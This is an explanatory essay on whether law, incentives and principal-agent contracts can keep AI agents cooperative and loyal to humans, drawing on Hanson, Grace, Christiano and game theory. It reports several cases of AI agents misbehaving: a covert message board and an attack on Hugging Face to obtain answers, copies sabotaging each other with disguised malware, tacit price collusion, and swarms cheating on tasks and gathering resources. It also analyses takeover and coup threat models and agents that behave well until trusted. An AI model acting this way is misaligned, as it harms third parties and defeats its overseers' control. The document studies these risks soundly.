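# Can self-interest keep AI agents aligned with one another? What economic models and experiments say

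## What it means for AI agents to be aligned with one another

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal, for itself or for someone else. Companies already use such agents to write software and set prices. As their number grows, agents working for different people will encounter one another more often, and they may need the same computing time, restaurant table or customer. Human societies handle such conflicts without making everyone want the same things. Law, property and the hope of future business give people self-interested reasons to behave decently. The economist Robin Hanson argues that similar arrangements could also prevent conflict among AI agents, and that they matter more than shared values. Critics reply that the agents might fight anyway, or might cooperate with one another in ways that harm humans.

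The two remaining questions are whether AI agents get along with each other and whether humans benefit when they do. The evidence on both includes arguments, formal models, simulations, experiments and observed cases.

The word "alignment" makes the two easy to confuse. In AI safety research it usually describes a relation between one AI system and the people it serves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as getting an individual system to act on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The report calls this the thin sense, and notes that some writers prefer a thick one, in which the system must also do what is good. In a popular version from the researcher Paul Christiano, the system tries to do what a particular human wants it to do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) stresses that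 this differs from sharing the human's values. An assistant of this type acts on its view of whether its user would like apples or oranges, and needs no preference of its own between them.

Alignment with humans means that an AI system tries to do what its users, or people in general, want. Mutual alignment means that AI agents act in ways compatible with one another's goals, whether because they share values or because doing so serves their own interests.

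### Four combinations

Both kinds of alignment sometimes occur together. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude buy and sell personal belongings for 69 employees, with no human involvement once negotiations began. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants later rated each deal on a seven-point scale, from lopsided towards one side to lopsided towards the other, and their ratings averaged close to the midpoint. But in parallel runs, some employees had a weaker model as their agent and got worse terms, yet rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger model did. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did.

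Agents can also serve their users and still get in each other's way. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several simulated researchers a separate agent. The agents shared one overnight computing budget that was too small for everybody's jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could freely message each other achieved 30% of the best attainable value, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. The gap probably arose because no agent took on deciding whose jobs mattered most. Hostility does not explain it, since the Opus agents never killed a colleague's job without consent.

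In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran simulated markets in which two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not hint at collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and under one wording of the instructions the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist owning both would. The result also holds with the much newer GPT-5.2.

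The firms in this experiment got what they asked for, but their customers were worse off. Whether the agents count as aligned with humans therefore depends on which humans one means. In a starker case, agents cooperated well on something that nobody, including their users, had asked for. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board during a cybersecurity evaluation and coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers.

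Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example of the last combination, in which agents have neither kind of alignment. Three copies of a Claude model had orders to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The agents took one another for saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, killed each other's processes on a loop and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's work, though many runs, especially with newer models, ended in a truce. Although the agents were trying to carry out their orders, they were not aligned with their users either, because a person who asks for a software rewrite does not want disguised malware on a shared server.

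*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a more general reason than these four examples to expect all of these combinations. The paper models a set of humans who each hand their decisions to one agent, and it separates failures of control from failures of cooperation. It is a failure of control if a self-driving car takes the motorway when its passenger would have preferred the seafront. It is a failure of cooperation if every car takes the motorway, as its passenger wished, and they all sit in a jam. Each kind of failure can stem from the agents' preferences or from their competence, so there are four things to measure. The paper proves that these are independent, meaning that with any three held fixed, there is a game in which the fourth takes any value from its minimum to its maximum. This result shows that each combination is possible, but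 not how often it will occur. It does mean that we cannot infer good relations among agents from the good behaviour of each one.

### Self-interest without selfishness

Economics is a natural place to look for help here. Its central theorems about markets concern rational agents pursuing their own interest, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents*. "Self-interest" here means pursuing one's own goals, whatever they are. It covers the stock example of a badly aligned AI, a hypothetical system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. That system is hardly selfish in the everyday sense, since it would melt itself down for wire if that yielded more paperclips. The term also covers an agent that works faithfully for its user, even one that haggles hard over the price of mosquito nets it is buying for a charity. The economic argument requires only that the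 agent has goals and responds to whatever advances them.

It is uncertain whether today's AI systems fit even that modest description. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models choose much as textbook maximisers would, but also work that casts doubt on whether the models have stable preferences at all. They also compare training an AI to writing a contract. Just as no contract can cover every contingency, no designer can specify everything that matters, so a system may end up with goals that nobody chose. This is a problem for economists as well as designers, because an agent's response to an incentive depends on the goals it actually has.

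### Two games

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, agree to swap a dataset for some computing time. Each can deliver or cheat. The table lists their payoffs, with A's first. Each agent's payoff is in units of whatever it pursues, such as paperclips or dollars for its user.

| | B delivers | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cheating whether B delivers (5 against 3) or cheats (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by delivering. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. It need not be good for anyone, and the only one in this game is for both to cheat.

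Both agents may cheat even if each wants exactly what its human wants and plays without error. Each side then gets 2 points less than if both had cooperated, which is 40% of the 5-point range between the best and worst payoffs. If the payoffs were 100, 99, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the loss would be 98%. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to total even when every human perfectly controls their agent.

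There are two ways out, and the same table shows how each works. One is shared values. Suppose each agent cares about the other's payoff as much as its own. It then values the outcome at 6 if both deliver, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so delivering is best whatever the other does. The agents don't have to care equally about both payoffs, but with these numbers each must give the other's payoff more than two-thirds of the weight it gives its own.

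The other route leaves the agents' goals alone and changes which actions serve them. Suppose a court fines any cheat 2.5 points. Cheating a partner who delivers now brings 2.5, less than the 3 from delivering, and cheating a cheat brings a loss of 1.5, worse than the 0 from delivering. Any fine above 2 makes delivering the better choice whatever the partner does, so the agents no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. The court is an institution, meaning a rule or practice, with its means of enforcement, that changes which actions are in agents' interest. Repeated dealings can also make cheating less rewarding, since a cheat may lose later trade.

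Alignment research tries to shape an agent's preferences, while the field of cooperative AI, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes it, takes preferences as given and looks for ways agents can cooperate even when their preferences differ.

Two agents built alike, each told to enrich its own user, have goals of the same form but no goal in common. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prize. Two contestants who both want to win it are rivals, whereas teammates who win or lose together have the same objective. Sourbut and colleagues show that even when agents' preferences are arbitrarily close, the only equilibrium can waste almost everything they could have gained. The traveller's dilemma, a textbook game, illustrates how this can happen. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, but if the numbers differ,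 the player who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so both gain from high numbers. Yet the best reply to 100 is 99, the best reply to 99 is 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, in which both players name 2.

Incentives have the opposite weakness. They can work on agents with nothing in common, provided someone can detect cheating and impose a penalty that takes away something the agent values. But a fine does not inherently protect outsiders. If the two agents were instead sellers who had promised each other to keep prices high, a fine for breaking the promise would hold their cartel together.

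In the prisoner's dilemma, agents fail to cooperate because each is tempted to defect, but agents can also fail when neither is tempted. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each can keep left or keep right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and get 1 each; otherwise they crash and get 0. This is a coordination game with two equilibria. Neither driver needs a threat of punishment to stay in one of them, but each needs a good guess about what the other will do. A focal point, which is an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect the others to, helps them make that guess.

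Good training alone does not supply that guess. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a now very old language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Each rule was sound, but the two conflicted, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without the special training failed twice.

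### How groups of agents go wrong

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such groups by whether the agents have the same objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective, like the cars on the narrow road. Conflict is failure among agents that have different objectives but could still gain by cooperating. Their definition of conflict includes any outcome in such a setting where one party could be better off without making another worse off, so it covers an overfished lake and a swap in which both sides cheat as well as a war. Collusion is cooperation where it is unwelcome, typically at the expense of a third party, and the pricing agents are the standard case.

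Collusion differs from miscoordination and conflict because it happens when agents are successfully aligned with one another. A reform that makes agents better at keeping their promises to each other would reduce conflict, but it could also make cartels more stable. It is also unclear whether more capable AI would help. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives work against the outcome people want and greater capability may make the problem worse.

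## Hanson's argument that law matters more than shared values

In "Prefer Law to Values", an October 2009 essay, Hanson argued that humans should rely on law to keep the peace with robots (by which he meant AI systems of every kind), as they do with one another. He had just asked a class of law and economics students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots that were easily killed and had no values of their own. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts mostly accepted that robots could be powerful but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought the main question was whether robots and humans can live under a law that both accept, and that both groups had missed it.

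### Choosing a country

Someone who has to leave their country and pick another would want friends nearby, good pay for their skills, cheap goods they like, and protection from theft and violence. A person choosing where to retire can ignore the pay, but the rest still applies. Neither would be likely to look for a country whose people are sickly and stupid, and they wouldn't choose based on how its people answer surveys about values.

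Hanson applies the same criteria to immigrants. Natives gain most from newcomers who are capable and keep the law. The newcomers' tastes matter a little, since those who love hiking will crowd the trails, while those who share the natives' taste in food will help keep the shops natives like open. The larger worries are that newcomers might vote to overturn the law that lets natives prosper, or might revolt if they are very unhappy. Hanson sees little other reason for natives to care what immigrants value, or for humans to care what robots value.

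This indifference rests on how trade works. A system that wants only to make paperclips might keep a baker's accounts and spend its fee on wire. The baker gets accurate accounts and has no reason to care about the paperclips. But this works only if the system can't get more wire by stealing from the baker, which the law is meant to prevent.

The essay divides the future into two eras. In the first, robots are not vastly more capable than humans and the two work together, so humans benefit when robots become more capable. In the second, robots are vastly more capable and humans have few skills to offer. Humans then live on what they own, like retirees choosing a country to live in, and mostly need robots to respect their property. Hanson expected that world to be rich enough for this "retirement income" to buy humans a comfortable place, though not a central one.

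While humans still work, a robot that robs or kills one also loses a useful partner. Once humans retire, it loses almost nothing, so human safety depends on property rights alone. An individual retiree who picks the wrong country can also move again, which humanity could not do.

Hanson's safeguard is that robots should use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans. If they settle their own disputes under the rules that protect a human's savings, they can't discard those rules without endangering their own property. The whole argument depends on this condition, because robots could in principle honour contracts with one another and ignore those with humans.

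### Why strangers' values seem frightening

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a powerful AI could be disastrous without being hostile, and that humans could not expect to survive in the long run if its values were neutral about their existence. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the usual reasons to fear foreigners.

One of those reasons dates from a time when our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger on sight was probably the safest course. Humans have since developed trade, contract, law and treaties, which also work between strangers. The parties have to be able to translate each other's languages and know what behaviour to expect, but they don't have to share values.

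Hanson takes more seriously the fear that richer newcomers will outbid everyone else for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. Similar values make this worse, because newcomers who preferred mountains would not compete for sea views. Hanson's historical example, the replacement of horses by cars, is less comforting. People who loved working with horses could expect lower relative wages, and the horses did far worse, since most could not earn enough to cover their keep.

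Humans, unlike horses, can own things. Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants even if others grow much richer. Liron Shapira's *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) quotes his forecast that within the next few centuries the world economy may start to double every few months or faster, instead of about every fifteen years, as it does now. Someone with $10,000 in shares that kept pace with an economy doubling every three months would have about $10 million after two and a half years.

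People without such shares would be in the horses' position. Hanson accepts this in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay that considers a sudden shift to an AI-run economy. Those who own AIs, or the hardware, energy, patents and land that AIs need, would do well. Almost everyone else would lose most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. Hanson proposes insurance that pays out of a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. But people, or benefactors acting for them, would have to buy it before the shift, and the insurer would have to honour it afterwards.

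The computer scientist David Duvenaud doubts that property rights would hold. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he compares humanity to a useless head of state in a machine economy it does not understand, surrounded by more interesting and powerful beings who may not think it deserves good outcomes. But he grants that keeping humans alive would be very cheap, and he has no decisive account of how they would eventually end up without even a small income. His argument casts doubt on the retirement comparison but does not refute it.

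Hanson's remaining fear is war and theft, which the last few centuries have reduced but not ended. Hanson thinks they declined because people got better at making commitments and monitoring important acts, and that empathy with distant foreigners had little to do with it. *Seek Peace, Not Values* therefore recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances of interest include both. It also recommends that they share the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible. In a note added to the post, Hanson says that robots' values make some difference, but that worrying about them distracts people from these priorities.

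### Many agents of similar power

Law can restrain only those weaker than its enforcers. Hanson's confidence in law therefore depends on a forecast that many AIs will have similar abilities and none will suddenly outgrow the rest.

*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) bases this forecast on the history of technologies such as energy and transport. In the forecast, many competing suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability at similar prices, and the systems improve gradually, displacing humans task by task. People help or harm each other mostly through roles such as employer, landlord or soldier, and competition limits the harm. A tenant can leave a bad landlord, and each army must consider all the others that might oppose it. Hanson expects competition to restrain AIs in these roles too, and expects other AIs to advise the humans who deal with them.

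The opposing view, which Hanson associates with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a few key insights could suddenly make one system stronger than all other powers on Earth. Hanson replies that progress can come in large jumps within a narrow field, but that these jumps average out over a category as broad as mental work. In a 2024 debate, which Shapira recounts in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Hanson added that spreading inventions has usually mattered more to growth than making them. It is therefore hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the rest for long, and it does best by trading with the rest.

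Shapira has two good replies. The first is that inventions spread slowly among humans because people have to learn them from one another, whereas one part of a large AI could pass an idea to another part in under a millisecond. The second is that humans shared growth with one another but not with other animals. Apes lost their habitat while humans prospered, and horses dropped out of the economy once they were no longer useful. On this view, a weaker party shares in growth only as long as it is useful or the stronger party cares about it, and in the retirement era it is no longer useful.

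Hanson also expects advanced AI to take longer to arrive than most people in the debate do. In 2024 he thought it quite possible that humans would still do some jobs better than AIs in 2100. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira puts Hanson's probability of an AI catastrophe below 1% and his own at around 50%.

Hanson often points out that firms and governments already outthink any individual, and that competition among them keeps them tolerable. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira answers that this tells us very little about AIs much more intelligent than any organisation. Our experience of living with firms is more relevant to the working era than to the retirement era.

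Gradual progress would give people time to notice problems and make a surprise attack by one system less likely. But it may not be enough to protect humans, because power could also pass gradually from them to AIs as a group. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) objects that Hanson too readily assumes that laws against killing or disempowering humans would still bind AIs once they held most of the hard power. A balance of power among AIs could keep them at peace with one another and still leave humans with no influence.

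### Would other agents stop a coup?

If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them to passengers, the firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI that runs the whole firm, or an army, could do substantial damage before its owners or government cut off its supplies. Hanson compares this to a coup, in which managers or officers stop answering to those they serve, and thinks the usual safeguards are mostly enough. Hanson also argues that one firm's loss of control is no great threat to others, and that where it could hurt bystanders, as with cars or nuclear power plants, liability insurance can cover their losses.

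Events in 2026 challenge Hanson's argument. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company that had no part in running them. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks. Hanson's remedy might still handle cases of this size, since Hugging Face could in principle claim damages. Insurance would help much less if the harm exceeded what any insurer could pay, or if an AI were strong enough to defy the court.

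Hanson wrote in 2022 that no machine learning system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". That remark is now out of date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that chose leaders and coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These agents organised themselves against their operators' wishes, though they did not try to seize a government. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson advised usually waiting for a problem to appear in substantial form before trying to deal with it. By that standard, it is time to work on uncontrolled groups of agents.

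Such incidents are still far from a coup. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force, but considers poorly controlled military AI a serious danger short of that. Steckler quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes a slower route that wouldn't require defeating any rival in battle. A rogue swarm might come to run an AI company and the development of its future systems, while governments and armies grow dependent on those systems.

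A human could also use AI to stage the coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* of AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, of secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and of a few people gaining sole access to the most useful capabilities. Today's plotters need soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. If AIs fill those posts and obey one person, a country could have millions of agents but only one independent power. The economist Roger Myerson (2026) likewise fears, in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI could concentrate global power enough to undermine vital political institutions. Hanson's premise therefore has to be about how many independent powers control the agents, which can't be determined by counting agents or suppliers.

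Rival AIs might also unite against humans. Hanson finds it implausible that they would all merge into a single system. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, defends the broader point that AIs are no more a natural coalition than clever people are. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. A plotter also has to tell recruits about the plan, and each of them might expose it.

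European colonial powers are a counterexample. They often fought one another, yet they divided much of Africa among themselves. An African ruler who trusted in the treaties that kept peace in Europe would have made a terrible mistake. Hanson responds to such comparisons by arguing that AIs start out differently, because humans build them and bring them into human society, each to serve particular people. That difference is real at the outset, but it is less clear that it would last after humans had stopped doing most of the work and running most of the firms.

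### Katja Grace's two replies

The researcher Katja Grace responded to Hanson's early posts with two arguments. One concerns what "shared values" means. Grace agrees with Hanson that having goals of the same form is worth little, as when two people each want pleasure for themselves. But people who want AI to share human values mean that it should want good things for them, which Grace argues would be worth far more than trade. Grace asks readers to compare what they gain from trading with the rest of the world to what they would gain if everyone else wanted above all to please them.

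Grace nevertheless thinks law deserves more attention, because it is easier to check whether an agent obeys the law than whether it has good values. Nobody can fully predict an agent more intelligent than themselves, so its conduct is weak evidence of its values. An outsider can more easily see whether it has broken a simple rule. People already treat companies this way. They may not know whether a paint maker cares about clean water, but they can forbid it from polluting the river. Programmers might know an AI's values better, but everyone else would have to trust the programmers. Grace makes an exception for an AI that quickly becomes strong enough to control everything. In that case, values probably matter most.

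Hanson comes closest to an answer in the Quillette essay, where he treats values as something the market will largely supply. Companies and their customers roughly choose the values implicit in an AI's behaviour, test them in unusual situations, and mostly bear the consequences of mistakes themselves. On this view, people can have both law and some of what Grace describes. Hanson's case therefore relies more on ordinary alignment work than the slogan of law over values suggests.

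In her other reply, Grace asks what holds law together. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants from everyone else. Law works when a large group commits to siding with victims, so that anyone strong enough to rob the weak faces a stronger group. This protects humans among powerful AIs only if those who hold most of the power keep that commitment.

Grace finds two reasons why law might hold among agents of any kind. Deserters from the group face punishment unless a majority deserts at once, which is hard to organise in secret. A successful robbery also sets a precedent, so the robbers may later be robbed themselves. Hanson makes the same point about what the Quillette essay calls "grabby" revolutions, in which a coalition seizes everyone else's assets.

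Fear of further revolutions can deter the first one. If 100 agents of equal power own 1 unit each, and every revolution destroys a fifth of all wealth, 51 agents who rob the other 49 end up with about 1.57 units each. But then 26 of the 51 can rob the other 25, and so on. A robber who can't tell which side it will be on next can expect an average of 1.25 units after two revolutions, 1.00 after three and 0.80 after four. The first robbery is therefore profitable on average if at most one more follows, but not if two do. By then only 14 of the original 51 robbers would own anything, a risk that would further deter agents that care about avoiding ruin.

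This deterrent is weaker when the victims are a clearly distinct group. If AIs robbed humans and there were no equally obvious group to rob next, each AI could expect no further revolutions and so expect to keep what it took. Grace therefore wants a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, with no clear boundary at which everyone would expect the law to stop applying. This supports Hanson's advice that humans and AIs live intermingled and share institutions.

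Grace also names two supports for law that AIs might lack, compassion and conformity. Most people would probably refuse to rob a helpless minority even if they could do it safely. Hanson's favourite example for his argument is that working adults don't kill all the retirees and take their property. Grace had already pointed out that such cases prove little, since people may spare the elderly out of sympathy or to look good. The treatment of groups the majority has no sympathy for, such as hated minorities, is better evidence. These groups often suffer terribly, though Grace thinks they usually fare much better than they would without law.

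Hanson answers that economists think people obey the law mainly because of threats of legal punishment and social disapproval, rather than altruism. He adds that AIs designed for roles that humans now fill would think and act roughly as humans do. With AIs, disapproval is less dependable than legal punishment, since it deters only an agent that minds it or loses business because of it. Enforcers also need a reason to carry out their threats on behalf of humans, who might by then have little to offer in return.

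### What has to be true for the argument to hold

For law to keep the peace among AI agents:

- No agent has as much power as all the others combined, and neither does any group that obeys one leader or can plot together undetected.
- Others can detect theft and violence, and can punish them in ways that the offender minds.

For humans to do well under that law:

- AIs use the same law among themselves as with humans, and there is no obvious line at which they could stop applying it.
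- AIs expect that robbing humans would put their own property at risk, so that humans are safe even from those that feel no sympathy.
- Humans own enough to live on before their work loses its value, and they keep control of it afterwards.
- When an organisation loses control of an AI, the harm to outsiders is no greater than the organisation or its insurer can pay for.

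## Principal-agent models: how keeping one AI loyal to a human differs

An AI agent can obey the law, respect everyone's property and still do its user's work badly. Hanson's case for law is about peace among many parties. Economists study the problem of one employer with an idle or disloyal employee separately, as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows or does things the principal can't see.

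The principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives an example of hidden knowledge. He recalls being sent at 23 to collect data for a Finnish conglomerate's investment plan. The factory managers knew their own business far better than headquarters did, and they wanted to know which figures would win their factories the most money. An employee who slacks off unobserved is an example of hidden action.

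AI agents raise both problems, as Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. An agent that secretly works against its user's wishes takes a hidden action. One that behaves well until people trust it with more power hides what kind of agent it is. The user can't easily check for either problem, because the agent has read things the user has not, nobody can reliably work out its aims from its internal numbers, and much of its reasoning may be hidden. Checking every step would also remove most of the benefit of delegating.

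### A contract that pays for results

Suppose the owner of a software firm asks an AI agent to find a serious fault in a program. The agent wants computing time for a goal of its own. A careful search uses 10 hours of the agent's computing time and has an 80% chance of finding the fault, while a quick look uses none and has a 40% chance. The owner sees only whether the agent finds the fault, and rewards it with computing time.

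With a flat fee, the agent takes a quick look and saves the 10 hours a careful search would take. With a bonus of *b* hours for success, it expects to net 0.8*b* − 10 from a careful search and 0.4*b* from a quick look, so it searches carefully once the bonus reaches 25 hours. Its expected pay is then 20 hours for 10 hours of work. The extra 10 hours are an agency rent, which is what an agent earns above the cost of its work because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. An owner who could watch the search would have to pay only 10 hours.

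The rent can still be worth paying. If finding the fault is worth 100 hours to the owner, a careful search leaves the owner with an average of 60 hours after the bonus, compared with 40 hours from a quick look with no bonus.

Competition doesn't remove the rent, even though other agents would do the job for less. An agent that offered to work for a bonus of 20 would expect to gain 6 hours from a careful search and 8 from a quick look, so the owner shouldn't believe its promise to be careful. A fine would remove the rent. If the owner pays 15 for success and collects 10 for failure, the agent just covers its costs. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), whose survey *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* supplies the model behind this example, therefore trace the rent to the agent having nothing to lose, which is true of an AI agent that owns nothing.

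Better evidence also reduces the rent. In this model, the rent equals the agent's cost divided by *L* − 1, where *L* is how many times likelier the agent is to get the bonus if it works than if it shirks. Here *L* is 2, and if it were 11, the rent would be 1 hour. Holmström showed more generally that a further signal is worth using in a contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. For example, if locks prevent burglaries but don't affect how much a burglar takes, an insurer learns nothing about the locks from the size of a loss. It should therefore make customers bear a fixed part of any loss and cover the rest in full.

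Hadfield and Koh note that people mostly dislike work, whereas AI developers could try to design agents with no wish to shirk. The principal would then owe the agents no rent for their effort. This depends on training to produce the intended goals, but training can itself create conflict between agent and principal. Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave a simple online shopping task to agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old, and found that the agents overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-4 stuck to its training more rigidly than GPT-3.5 did.

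### Hanson's dispute with Christiano

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes humans losing control gradually. AI helps people more with what they can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, than with what they want, such as reducing crime. For a while people notice the difference and improve the measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for that, and an automated police force might keep reported crime down by suppressing complaints. Meanwhile, training may produce some systems that seek influence for themselves. They would score well in training, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would keep behaving well until a crisis in which so many automated systems failed together that humans could not recover.

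Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this claim about agency does not fit what economists know about the subject. He expects rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If every amount in the software example doubles, the agent's rent rises from 10 to 20, but the owner's gain also rises, from 60 to 120. On Hanson's reading, Christiano expects the agents' share to grow so much faster than the total that humans end up far worse off. Hanson knows of no support for this in the literature, where economists typically assume perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, agents and still find modest rents. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable ones. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to argue for it.

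Economic research supports part of Christiano's worry. Holmström concluded from 25 years of work on incentives that strong financial rewards inside firms can do great harm, and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. At the bank Wells Fargo, bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts, a small-scale example of the gap Christiano describes between the measure and the goal. The case shows that pursuing a measured result harder can leave the principal worse off, though it doesn't show that such gaps end in catastrophe, since the bank survived.

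### What the models leave out

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with cases of real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. The cases illustrate Armstrong's main point, that economists mostly study agents under strong institutions that punish the worst betrayals. Hanson's argument works for AI only if institutions or rivals can punish AI agents as well. The cases don't show that cleverer ministers are more dangerous, because ministers have deposed adult rulers too, and we would need to know whether they did so less often.

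Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), who searched the literature and consulted several economists, agree that most models assume courts enforce contracts, but they don't consider this the main problem. They say contracts could hold while AIs are about as capable as humans, or if other AIs enforce them. They also argue that people would stop using AIs that they couldn't hold to a contract. That argument is less convincing if AIs breach their contracts only after people depend on them.

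Carlier and Davidson found two larger gaps. One is that economists rarely study a principal who is less rational than the agent, which is the situation people fear with AI. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that do. The assumption of perfect rationality helps Hanson's argument less than it seems to, because a model in which every agent is perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents get smarter, and it usually makes the principal perfectly rational too.

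The other gap is that the principal in these models nearly always knows every action open to the agent. In the software example, the worst thing the agent can do is take only a quick look. Suppose it could also sell the firm's customer records, and the owner has never thought of this. No bonus for finding faults would prevent the sale. An economist could add the theft to the model, but the owner's loss would then follow directly from that assumption, and the model would not show how likely a real AI is to have such options.

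Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that the scenario does not need unusually high rents. AI agents could gain influence by earning ordinary rents and saving them. The worst harm would come later, from how they used that influence. If an employee spends a bonus on a gun and shoots the employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent. Hanson also accepts that AIs which earn and save might come to own most capital, but he treats this as a separate, well-known concern.

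Hanson replied to Carlier and Davidson that critics can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory. He added that real principals constantly face actions they never thought of, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered much. He is right that nobody has shown that greater ability alone increases an agent's share, so a forecast of soaring rents needs its own argument. But modest rents in models where agents can only work or shirk are no evidence against theft or a seizure of power, as his critics point out. Even the ordinary problem may be harder with AI. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

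### Paying rivals by comparison

Hanson lists factors that make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents that are hard to replace, and agents that can easily coordinate. AI might make replacement less of a problem, because developers can copy an AI cheaply and its user need not depend on a single agent. But it might make coordination more of a problem, because copies may coordinate easily.

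Suppose the program has two parts with one fault in each, and the owner assigns one part to agent A and the other to agent B. Each agent still succeeds 80% of the time with a careful search and 40% with a quick look. Their results are correlated, because the same programmer wrote both parts and may have made the faults both easy or both hard to find. If both agents search carefully, there is a 68% chance that both succeed, a 12% chance each that only A or only B does, and an 8% chance that both fail.

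The owner now pays an agent only if it succeeds and the other fails. When both succeed, the faults may simply have been easy, so being the only one to succeed is better evidence of careful work. Against a careful rival, an agent has a 12% chance of being the only one to succeed if it is careful and a 4% chance if it takes a quick look, so *L* rises from 2 to 3. The rent falls from 10 hours to 5. The bonus has to be 125 hours, but the owner rarely pays it.

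Rivalry is useful here only because it provides information. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981), Holmström wrote, "Competition per se is worthless." If luck affected each agent independently, comparing them would not help the owner. Nalebuff and Stiglitz find in *Prizes and incentives* that, with enough contestants, relative pay may come close to what the parties could achieve with perfect information. That sounds promising for AI agents, since a user could set dozens of copies to work on similar tasks.

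But the contest also creates a game between the agents. The table shows each agent's expected payoff in hours, after costs, with A's first.

| | B searches carefully | B takes a quick look |
|---|---|---|
| **A searches carefully** | 5, 5 | 45, 5 |
| **A takes a quick look** | 5, 45 | 25, 25 |

With a bonus slightly above 125, each agent does better by searching carefully, whatever the other does. Yet both would be better off if both took a quick look. As Fleckinger and colleagues point out, relative pay puts agents in a prisoner's dilemma, and the owner wants them to keep searching carefully rather than cooperate by both taking a quick look.

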